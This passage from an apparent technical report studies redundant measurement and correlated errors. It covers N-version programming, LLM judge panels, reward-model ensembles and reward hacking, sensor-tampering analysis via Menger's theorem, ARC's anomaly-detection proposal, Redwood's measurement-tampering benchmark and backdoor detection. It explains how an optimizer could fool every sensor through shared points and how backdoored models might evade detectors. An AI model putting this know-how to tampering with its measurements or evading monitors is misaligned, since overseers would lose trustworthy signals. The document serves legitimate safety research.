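independent readings. To see why, write σ² for the variance of one channel's error. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Correlated errors cancel less, and the variance of their average is (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ). An average of m independent readings has variance σ²/m, and the two variances match when m equals the formula.

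With a correlation of ρ = 0.1, 20 channels count as about 7 independent ones, and 100 count as about 9. The effective number never exceeds 10, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as n grows. In the earlier example, a rule that required every channel to be positive needed 14 separate forgeries. If the effective number were also the number of separate forgeries, a correlation of 0.05 would raise the number of channels needed from 14 to 45, and at 0.1 no number of channels would be enough. This is only a rough guide, since the formula describes the accuracy of an average, not the effort needed to fool the individual channels.

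The formula also accounts only for pairs. Suppose the three instruments that each wrongly report a diamond on 1% of empty nights now have a correlation of 0.1 between any two. Each pair is then wrong together on about 0.11% of those nights, instead of 0.01% if they were independent. The effective number is 2.5 whether all three are never wrong together or are wrong together every time two of them are, which is about one empty night in 900. If the owner's readout rule requires all three to agree, it never wrongly reports a diamond in the first case. In the second, it does so about a thousand times as often as the one empty night in a million that independence would give.

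### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers tested the assumption of independence in the 1980s. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without talking to one another, and the system compares the outputs or takes a majority vote. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. If programs fail independently, the chance that N of them fail together is roughly the Nth power of the chance that one does.

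Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes even when they work separately. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), they had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine write 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

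The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. At least three failed together on 704 inputs, where fewer than one would be expected, and eight failed together on two inputs.

Programs from different universities often failed together, so a shared teacher or classroom does not explain the result. Some of the shared errors came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds the numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked only one of these angles.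 Even the most experienced real-time programmer wrote a program that had several faults in common with others.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so that different people go wrong in the same places, or that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If testing is the reason, the same thing would happen to any set of channels that an owner maintains by watching for disagreement. The owner would investigate and repair one of them when the scale and the camera disagree, but would not notice a mistake that both make. After years of careful maintenance, the remaining errors would be mostly shared ones.

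Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts. They did not claim that it never works, because their programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Some advocates of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

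When the required failure rate is very low, more testing cannot settle whether the channels fail separately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for life-critical systems, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to take it as given. To confirm that the vault's three instruments err together on only one night in a million, the owner would have to keep records for thousands of years.

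N-version programming was rare for a long time because three programs cost about three times as much as one. Language models have made programs cheap to write, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment again with many implementations of one specification. How much they gain will depend on whether different language models make different mistakes.

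### Language models that give the same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to about 14,000. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. The average was 42% in the larger group of models and 60% in the smaller one, compared with 13% and 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models with nothing else in common could still exceed the random rate by choosing the same plausible wrong answer, but a forger could exploit that kind of match too.

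Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models. In the group of 71, the rate was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Replacing old judges with better ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining errors overlap more.

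Developers now commonly use panels of language models as judges, on the theory that the majority will be right when a single judge is wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, taking the most common answer among 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6.

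The panel of nine judges was right on 72% of the questions, no better than its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the errors may be reasonable readings, but Kohli estimates that difficult questions explain only 7% to 14% of the shortfall.

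Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges that pick the better of two responses. The table gives Kohli's results and theirs, which cover 400 pairs. The two studies used different tasks, so the accuracy figures are comparable only among the rows from Hossain and colleagues.

| Judges | Number of judges | Correlation of errors | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
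|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two kinds of prompt | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Hossain and colleagues: those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90% |
| Hossain and colleagues: those six and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

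The three most accurate judges have the smallest effective number, even though they come from three companies. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding five weak judges to the six strong ones doubled the effective number and made the majority slightly more accurate, but the best three alone still did better. A panel can reach a high effective number by including judges that make many mistakes of their own, so a high effective number is not a goal in itself.

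Hossain and colleagues could not identify why the strong models err alike. Adjusting for how difficult each question was for the small models made almost no difference on these pairs. Further training on human preferences, which developers also use for frontier models, made three small models slightly less correlated.

They also found that the average correlation rises when most judges make the same mistake. But when a mistake is confined to a smaller group, the correlation can fall while the majority's decisions get worse. So in real panels, as with the three instruments, the behavior of pairs does not determine what happens to the whole set.

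Measuring any of this requires knowing which answers are wrong. If every judge makes the same error, their scores look the same as if every judge were correct. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) credits Afrin and Shihab with showing that nobody can identify a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a panel against a small set of trusted examples, which in the vault would mean nights when somebody has examined the diamond by hand.

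### Reward models under optimization

All of these tests used ordinary questions that nobody had chosen to fool the judges. Experiments with reward models are more like the vault. A *reward model* learns from human comparisons to score a language model's responses, and developers then train the language model to get high scores. In *reward hacking*, the scores rise but the responses don't get better. An *ensemble* combines several reward models, so each one is a channel and the method of combining them is the readout rule.

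Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, built ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training data. A much larger model stood in for human judgment, labelling the training comparisons and giving the true score of each final response. In some experiments, the researchers mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a penalty when the models disagreed.

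They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, the true score never declined if the ensemble used the lowest score or the penalty for disagreement. With the average, the true score declined when the labels were noisy, because one reward model that greatly overrates a response can pull the average up. Using an ensemble instead of a single reward model raised the final true score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

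Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself over many steps, was a harder test. The ensembles alone reduced the decline in the true score, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model stopped it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to stop the decline, which made the final responses noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, reached a less favorable conclusion using human preferences. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. All were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when two reward models from different starting models picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Ensembles need this variety, and those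 whose members came from different starting models resisted reward hacking better than those whose members shared one.

Ensembles brought modest gains. When a single large reward model chose the best of many summaries, a separate evaluator preferred that summary to the original language model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a starting model, and to 90% with one whose members had different starting models.

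Then the researchers looked for ways to get high scores from every member of an ensemble, and found five. A model trained to be helpful wrote roughly half its responses as lists, compared with about 8% in the human data. A model trained to summarize produced summaries about twice as long and copied much more from the source. A model trained to be factually accurate wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors. Adding more reward models that rewarded the same behavior would not have helped in any of these cases.

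Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how the reward models behave outside their training data. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, so each model learned that longer is somewhat better. On summaries similar to the training data, the models differ in detail, and their disagreement is a useful warning. Far from that data, they all extend the same trend and give very long summaries high scores. The correlation between the models' rankings fell as reinforcement learning went on, but they all still overrated long summaries.

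More recent work has found the same limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a small language model on arithmetic word problems, using the average verdict of four evaluators as the reward. One evaluator was the model itself, and the other three came from different developers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. Averaging is a weak readout rule, and a stricter one might have done better, but using evaluators from different developers was not enough to prevent the decline. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that varying seeds or models does not guarantee that the errors an optimizer reaches will vary.

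There is also a theoretical case for ensembles. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds how much true reward a model loses by optimizing a proxy, in terms of how far the proxy is from the true reward on the original model's responses. Averaging several reward models can give a proxy closer to the true reward than any one of them, which tightens the bound. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between the models, so an error they all share remains in the bound in full.

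### What a search does to correlation

Ordinary correlation would be a good guide to how much extra judges help if errors followed the same pattern at every score. Suppose that the true quality of plans and each judge's error follow bell curves with the same spread, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.1. If a search picks the plan that a single judge scores highest, about half of that plan's scoring advantage over an average plan is real and the rest is error. With the average of 20 judges, 87% is real, and more judges can't raise this above 91%. These percentages stay the same however many plans the search considers, so correlation limits the benefit of adding judges but doesn't stop a harder search from finding better plans.

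Errors don't have to follow such a pattern. Suppose 14 judges err independently on 1% of plans but also share a blind spot that affects one plan in a billion, as rare as the earlier plan that fooled every instrument at once. A long enough search would still find such a plan, but tests on ordinary plans would give a correlation of about one in ten million and an effective number indistinguishable from 14. Correlation is an average over plans, weighted by how often each kind turns up, so a very rare plan adds almost nothing to it, however high its score.

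An optimizer can find the blind spot without being told about it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an experiment in which an optimizer found that a judge gave higher scores to text containing certain keywords, although nothing directed it to them. Copying the keywords was an easier way to raise the score than doing the task precisely. The experiment had only one judge. With a panel, a trick that works on every judge raises the score more than a trick that works on one, so a search will tend to keep the shared tricks.

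For small changes to an input, the relevant correlation is between the directions in which each channel is easiest to fool. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks that do several tasks with one image, such as labelling every object and estimating distances. For each task, they considered the gradient of the error, which points in the direction in which a small change to the pixels increases that error fastest. An attacker who wants to increase the average error over M tasks follows the average of these gradients, and gradients that point in unrelated directions largely cancel. Mao and colleagues prove that the network's vulnerability to small changes is proportional to

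√[ (1 + (2/M) Σ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)/Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ)) / M ],

where rᵢ is the gradient for task i and the sum runs over every pair of tasks. If all pairs have the same correlation ρ, this simplifies to

√[ (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M ],

which is one divided by the square root of the effective number. So a network with 20 tasks and a correlation of 0.1 is 38% as vulnerable as a network with one task, compared with 22% if the tasks were independent. However many tasks it has, it will stay at least 32% as vulnerable.

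The researchers then tested networks on pictures of streets and rooms. Learning a second task made a network more resistant to attacks on the first in 90 of 110 combinations, with an average improvement of about 10%. The networks were still easy to fool. A strong attack reduced one network's score for labelling street scenes from 48.6 to 10.2. The same attack reduced the score from 49.6 to 11.2 when the network had also learned to reconstruct the image.

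The theorem also assumes that the gradients average to zero, and it describes the typical vulnerability over ordinary images. But an optimizer that can choose the image can look for one where the gradients point the same way, and the other tasks give no protection there.

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a similar weakness in natural latents. Suppose a million-bit message is sent down a line and a million bits come out. One observer is nearly certain that the line copies the message perfectly, but allows a chance of one in 2⁵⁰ that the output is unrelated noise. A second observer has these probabilities reversed. Their distributions are about 50 bits apart, which is roughly the amount of evidence needed to convert one observer to the other's view. For the first observer, the message itself is a natural latent to within about a billionth of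 a bit. For the second, the two ends share practically nothing, so an empty latent is natural to about the same precision, and the two latents differ by a million bits. Picking the best of 2⁵⁰ plans can shift a distribution by up to about 49 bits, so channels that are almost perfectly redundant under ordinary conditions could have nothing in common under a search that hard. Building the latents by resampling is a partial repair, which leaves the two observers within about 100 bits of each other on what each value of the latent implies about the data. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* proves that if a latent stays natural when the weights on several mixed distributions change, it is also approximately natural in each of them.

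### Agreement that only looks independent

The same problem arises in the evidence for scientific theories. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt defended trusting a result more when several independent methods lead to it, but he warned that the independence can be an illusion. In one of his examples, about a dozen mathematical models implied that group selection, the idea that evolution can favor traits because they help whole groups of organisms, hardly ever matters. The biologist Michael Wade found that the models agreed partly because they shared several simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weak. One was that migrants from all the groups mix in a single pool before they start new groups.

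Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that independent evidence isn't always stronger than repeated evidence from one source. In their model, a reliable instrument always gives the right answer and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose a camera has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable camera shows a diamond 10% of the time. If one camera shows a diamond twice, the odds that the diamond is there go up by a factor of 26. If two such cameras, independent of each other, each show it once, the odds go up by a factor of only about 12. An unreliable camera would rarely show a diamond twice, so the repeated reading is good evidence that the camera works.

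The comparison reverses when an unreliable camera is a forged one. A forged camera shows a diamond every time, so a second reading from it adds nothing, and the two readings together raise the odds by a factor of 1.25. Readings from two independent cameras raise them by a factor of about 1.56. An owner who worries about breakdowns can learn a lot by testing one camera repeatedly, but one who worries about forgery needs a second camera. The factor of 1.56 assumes that a thief who has forged one camera is no more likely than anyone else to have forged the other.

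## What lies upstream of all the channels

Two cameras may come from different makers and break at different times, yet send their pictures to the same recorder. A thief who reprograms the recorder can forge both pictures without touching either camera. The recorder is a *shared upstream cause*, a single variable that several channels depend on, so anyone who controls it controls all of them. An owner who studies the cameras' past errors won't notice the problem if the recorder has always worked.

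### Counting separate paths

The owner can look for shared causes by drawing a graph with the diamond at one end, the learned concept at the other, and an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. Light from the pedestal reaches ten cameras, the cameras send their pictures to a recorder, and the recorder feeds the learned concept. The diamond also presses on a scale and bends a light beam, and the scale and the beam's detector each have their own cable to the system.

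Suppose an optimizer can take over points between the two ends and make them behave as they would if the diamond were there. If it controls at least one point on every path, no sign of an empty pedestal reaches the concept, so its value goes high. If it leaves one path alone, that path still delivers a true reading, and a rule that requires every channel to be positive rejects the forgery. To get past that rule, the optimizer must control a set of points that blocks every path. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that the size of the smallest such set equals the largest number of paths that share no intermediate point. If that number is three, the optimizer needs at least three points, because each point can block only one of those three paths. The harder half of the theorem is that three well-chosen points are enough to block every path.

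In this drawing, a thief must tamper with at least three points to fool every sensor, even if there are a thousand cameras. Without the scale and the beam, one point would be enough. Giving each camera its own recorder wouldn't help, because all the cameras still depend on the light leaving the pedestal, which a thief can replace with a picture on a screen. The channels can also share a point at the very end. The Alignment Research Center worries that if a "sensor reading" is simply whatever ends up in a dataset in some datacenter, an AI that took over could erase the evidence from every sensor at once.

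An optimizer never needs to control more points than Menger's number, and often it needs fewer. For example, under a majority rule over three paths, forging two is enough. Some points can also set the channels without lying on any path from the diamond. If one server sends software updates to all the instruments, whoever controls the server controls the instruments, even though the diamond has no effect on the server. So the owner has to trace back from each channel to everything that could alter it. Once the graph is complete, a computer can quickly find the smallest blocking set, even among thousands of points, but completing the graph is hard when the vault is too complicated for its owner to operate.

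### The price of the shared point

The earlier comparison assumed that each forgery takes 3 units of effort and guarding the diamond takes 40, so 14 instruments were enough to make guarding easier than forging if all had to be positive. Suppose an optimizer can also reprogram a recorder for 15 units, another invented figure.

| Arrangement | Cheapest complete forgery | Cheaper than guarding the diamond? |
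|---|---|---|
| 14 instruments, each with its own line | 42 | no |
| 14 instruments on one recorder | 15 | yes |
| 1,000 instruments on one recorder | 15 | yes |
| 1,000 instruments on two recorders | 30 | yes |
| 14 instruments on three recorders, in groups of 5, 5 and 4 | 42 | no |

For each recorder, the optimizer either forges the instruments one by one or reprograms the recorder, whichever takes less effort. Instruments beyond the fifth on a recorder therefore add no protection. The owner can instead install a third recorder, or make a single one so secure that reprogramming it takes more than 40 units of effort. Forging is worthwhile for the optimizer whenever setting the shared points takes less effort than setting the fact itself. Adding up the effort across recorders is valid only if each takes separate work, which is false if they all run the same faulty software.

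### Three places for a shared cause

Some shared causes do no harm. A good lock on the vault door affects the camera, the scale and the beam, but only by keeping the diamond on the pedestal. An optimizer that raises the concept's value by locking the door has done what the owner wanted. An optimizer can't exploit a cause upstream of the fact if that cause affects the channels only through the fact. The AI that runs the SmartVault is upstream of the diamond too, but it can also move the cameras, so it can affect the channels without going through the diamond.

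A shared point between the fact and the channels, such as the recorder or a cable duct that carries every signal, does offer an exploit. On ordinary nights the readings that pass through it are evidence about the diamond, and the learned concept may track the diamond very well. Setting the shared point directly breaks that connection without moving the diamond. The owner can guard the point or build a route around it.

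In the remaining case, the channels share the pattern of light in the room, not the fact that the diamond is there. Ten cameras agree on the light, and they would agree just as well if a screen produced it. The mediation condition from the start of the report shows the difference. A shadow across the pedestal dims all ten pictures, so they are independent given the pattern of light but not given the diamond's presence. On every ordinary night, that pattern looks like a diamond only when the diamond is there, so a system can learn "diamond-like light" and make no mistakes on the records. Securing the recorders and cables won't help, because the system already reports correctly on the light, while the owner cares about the diamond.

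A scale can fix this, but more cameras can't, because light from a screen weighs nothing. The owner can also test what the channels follow by covering the diamond with a cloth, which changes the light but leaves the diamond in place. If all ten cameras then register an empty pedestal while the scale reading hardly changes, the cameras were measuring light.

### Why a mediator carries the concept

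Wentworth and Lorell's paper proves that any mediator (a latent that meets the mediation condition) determines every latent that meets the redundancy condition. This theorem gives a more general reason to look for shared points.

The proof for two channels is short. An observer can compute the redundant latent R from the camera alone or from the scale alone, and the two results always agree. Once the mediator's value is fixed, the camera and the scale are independent, so the two results are independent too. Two quantities that are independent and always equal must be constant, so each value of the mediator allows only one value of R.

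The result survives small errors. If the channels still share e bits of information once the mediator M is known, and each alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about R, then

H(R | M) ≤ e + 2ε.

For two instruments that are wrong 1% of the time, ε is 0.081, so anything that explains all of their agreement leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. If the light in the room explains all the agreement among the cameras, then the light determines every concept that each camera reveals on its own.

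Setting a mediator doesn't necessarily set the channels. The theorem describes one probability distribution, and the arrows in Wentworth and Lorell's diagrams represent ways of factoring that distribution, not what causes what. Wentworth and Lorell note that one channel always mediates trivially between itself and the other, since once the camera's picture is known, the scale's reading gives no further information about it. By the theorem, the picture then determines whether the diamond is there, and on ordinary nights it does. But painting a diamond into the picture won't put one on the pedestal or move the scale. Two vaults could produce identical records even if only one has a shared recorder, so the owner needs the wiring diagram or an experiment to tell them apart.

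### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much a shared cause matters. The *beta-factor model*, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for safety systems in nuclear plants, divides each component's failures into two parts. If a component fails with probability Q, a fraction β of its failures come from events that disable every component at once, and the rest happen independently. The chance that all n components fail together is then about

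βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

If 20 channels each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all 20 err together is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. If instead a fraction β = 0.01 of each channel's errors comes from a shared event that makes every channel err, that event has probability 10⁻⁴, and the chance that all 20 err together can't be lower. Most of the benefit of redundancy comes from the second channel, which cuts the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000. A third cuts it to about 1 in 9,900, and the other 17 together cut it to about 1 in 10,000. From there, halving β reduces the risk more than adding any number of channels. Engineers commonly assume values of β between 1% and 10%, so this example is optimistic.

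As with the judges' shared blind spot, an event this rare barely raises the correlation between channels. Here the correlation is about 0.01, so the 20 channels would count as nearly 17 independent ones. The owner probably wouldn't have seen the event either, since a chance of 1 in 10,000 per night means once in 27 years on average.

The model also covers only accidents. Its floor of 10⁻⁴ is the chance that the shared event happens by itself. An optimizer that can cause the event, for example by reprogramming the recorder, brings the event's probability close to 1.

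### Whether agreement has its normal cause

When an optimizer controls the shared point, the readings look the same as when the diamond is safe, but the vault's predictor may still compute its forecast differently in the two cases. The Alignment Research Center therefore proposes asking whether the diamond appears on camera "for the normal reason". The owner starts with records in which the diamond appeared safe because it was safe. A method then has to explain, in terms of the predictor's weights, why the forecasts show such a specific pattern, in which views from several angles agree and the diamond stays in place. For each new plan, the method checks whether the same explanation accounts for the forecast.

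In one example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the picture doesn't change. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting from a stable arrangement of atoms, but here it does so because the robber studied the diamond's appearance and copied it. Even a copy that was perfect down to the last atom would count as abnormal. A diamond usually keeps its shape because small disturbances can't dislodge its atoms, whereas here the robber arranged for an enormous disturbance to leave no trace.

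The records may contain a few unnoticed cases of tampering, so the method needs a tolerance. Suppose that when the diamond appears safe, nobody tried to steal it 95% of the time, a lock stopped the thief 4.99% of the time, and tampering produced the picture 0.01% of the time. With a tolerance of 0.1%, the method considers every set of reasons that covers at least 99.9% of the records. Such a set can leave out tampering but not the lock. A plan that relies on tampering therefore has no explanation under at least one of these sets, and the method rejects it. The method would also reject a plan that relies on a legitimate reason as rare as tampering. The Center's extreme example has a billion equally common reasons and a tolerance of one in a billion, so the method would flag even an ordinary night.

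New honest plans are a more serious difficulty. If the records contain no attempted theft, a clever defence against a thief is as unfamiliar as tampering, and the method may reject both. The Center sees no fix with one sensor, because the normal reason for the picture could be either "nobody tried to steal it" or "the diamond is safe". With a camera and a pressure plate, the method can look for the nearest point where the causes of the two readings meet. The absence of thieves and the clever defence both keep the diamond safe, and the safe diamond produces both readings. A robber who tampers with the camera and the plate produces each reading by a separate route. So the method requires an explanation of each reading on its own, then checks whether those explanations also account for the agreement between the readings.

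Extra channels can make forgery harder, and if they are of different kinds, they can also identify which point in the graph the owner means. Ten camera pictures have a common cause in the light in the room, so a plan that projects an image of the diamond might pass. A picture and the plate's reading have a common cause further back, an object with the right look and weight. That is closer to what the owner wants, although a good enough counterfeit would still pass. The Center had mostly set this refinement aside until it could say more precisely what an explanation is.

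### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

The proposal assumes that some efficient method can distinguish two different mechanisms that give the same result. Paul Christiano's best candidate for a counterexample, in a post for the Alignment Research Center, comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and dividing aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail quickly.

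The number 561 equals 3 × 11 × 17, yet it passes the Fermat test for every choice of a, because subtracting 1 from each of its factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Such numbers are called Carmichael numbers. If each choice of a counts as a channel, every channel wrongly classifies 561 as prime, and adding channels doesn't help. Somebody who learned "prime" as "passes the Fermat test" could go for years without a mistake. But if they searched for a prime with some property that is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search might return a Carmichael number.

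The Rabin–Miller test is better than the Fermat test because it uses the fact that, for a prime n, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 give 1 when squared modulo n. For example, 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. People had the Fermat test for a long time before they had better ones, and Christiano sees no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically. Similarly, a predictor could learn a concept of "the diamond is safe" that also covers tampering, at a time when nobody knows how to make it learn the sharper concept.

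Christiano knows of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms give the same result and no efficient method can tell them apart. This only slightly reassures him, because the claim that no such case exists would be striking, and researchers have hardly begun to state it precisely. He guesses that there is about a 20% chance that some formal version is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no version is, he expects the problem to extend well beyond this proposal. Training a model to answer honestly can't work if there is no efficient test for it to learn, and examining its internals wouldn't reveal one either. One fallback is to make the sensors so secure that random actions never fool them by accident, and then to look for signs of deliberate tampering in whatever proposes the actions. He considers detecting those signs the main obstacle.

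### The measurement-tampering benchmark

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built the first experimental test of these ideas. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) made four collections of texts. Each text describes a situation and comes with several yes/no measurements of one outcome. In the *trusted* part of each collection, the measurements always match the truth. In the larger *untrusted* part they sometimes don't, and a detector is trained without the true answers for this part.

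One collection represents the vault as short computer programs. Each program creates a list containing a diamond object, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. The program then measures the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the contents are printed. In one forgery, the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock of the same hardness, and the protector has rewritten the other two measurements to give the expected answers. The researchers had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Among the untrusted programs, all three measurements were positive but false in 10%, positive and true in 40%, and in conflict in 15%.

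The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried to turn it into a detector. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The most successful method trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements conflict. Conflicting measurements are a sign of tampering that partly failed. The researchers hoped the probe would also detect tampering that succeeded.

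| Collection | Measurements | Outcome in question | How detection went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | shine, hardness, printed name | the diamond is still there | 0.93 for the tampering probe |
| Generated stories | a bank's website, a call to the bank, its transactions | an AI made its target profit | the tampering probe did best but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | emotions, predictions and film references in an edited text | the original text met a certain condition | the tampering probe beat simple methods but fell well short |
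| Function correctness | 5 to 10 test cases | a program is correct | no method improved much on simple ones |

Two other methods scored 0.91 and 0.89 on the vault programs. The second, exclusion fine-tuning, was meant to exploit the fact that one internal variable, the diamond's presence, drives all three predictions. A version without one of its two parts scored 0.90, so the researchers doubt that this is why it worked. According to the paper's results section, all the methods fell well short of a probe trained on the true answers on these programs, but the summary table shows four of them coming close.

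The tampering probe depends on the channels having separate paths, because it learns from cases where tampering falsified some measurements but not others. If a thief reprograms a recorder that all the channels share, either every measurement is falsified or none is, so a failed attempt may leave no conflict to learn from. The two datasets with the weakest results contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, but their prediction tasks are also harder, so the missing evidence may not explain the weak results. Roger and colleagues admit that some kinds of tampering may never leave such evidence. Their approach also can't distinguish an AI that defended the sensors against a thief from one that tampered with them, because in both cases someone's interference could have affected the readings.

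The experiments used fixed collections and put no optimization pressure on the detectors. With a threshold meant to let through 5% of the fakes, the tampering probe let through 3.8%. That would be a useful filter if fakes were rare accidents. But if each fake had an independent 3.8% chance of passing, an optimizer that tried 100 of them would have a 98% chance of getting at least one through.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, doubted that anybody can build robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do. The Redwood researchers think that checking concrete, short-term results, such as whether a power plant is generating electricity, would be enough in many cases. They concede that it wouldn't be enough for judging work like alignment research, where people may recognise success only at the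 end. Their later post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, treats tampering detection as part of the wider problem of training a strong model on a weaker one's labels. They expect tampering detection to be easier than the general problem, but less valuable to solve.

### Later tests

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method for cases where the channels agreed on something other than the fact. It trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled data, then shows them new, unlabelled examples and pushes them to disagree more firmly wherever they already disagree most. In the vault, one classifier might come to follow the diamond and another the light. Somebody with a few true labels from the new examples can then pick the right one. The paper reports competitive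 results on Redwood's benchmark, even without the measurements from the untrusted part. The method needs a lower bound on how often the two concepts differ in the new data. On other tasks, a version that assumed they differ at least half the time did poorly when they differed less often, and an owner may not know how common tampering is.

Looking for unusual mechanisms directly has given mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. Their detectors learned from easy Alice questions and had to spot the faulty rule on hard Bob questions. The best detectors with access to unlabelled test data scored 0.79 on one model and between 0.78 and 0.94 on the other, using the same measure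 as Redwood. No detector worked on every task and model. Using more names made most tasks harder, which suggests that detectors in the original setup had partly been detecting the name. The detectors tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97 between the scores of two of them, so combining them would add little.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, report much better scores on the narrower problem of detecting backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how well it still fits each answer. If a new answer comes from the same mechanism as the trusted ones, the fits should improve and worsen together. Their method scored above 0.98 on several kinds of backdoor in language models.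 It also worked on models altered to hide their backdoors from detectors that read activations, though an attacker who knew about this method might alter a model to evade it instead.

The theory behind it is that a planted behaviour has to use weights that can change without disturbing normal behaviour, since otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) questions a related assumption, pointing out that detectors that look for unusual activations can miss a backdoor acquired early in training if it works through the model's normal machinery. Tampering with a vault could be hard to detect for the same reason. A predictor may use the same model of light and lenses to work out how a photograph of a diamond and a real diamond will look on camera, so hardly any of its activity would look unfamiliar.
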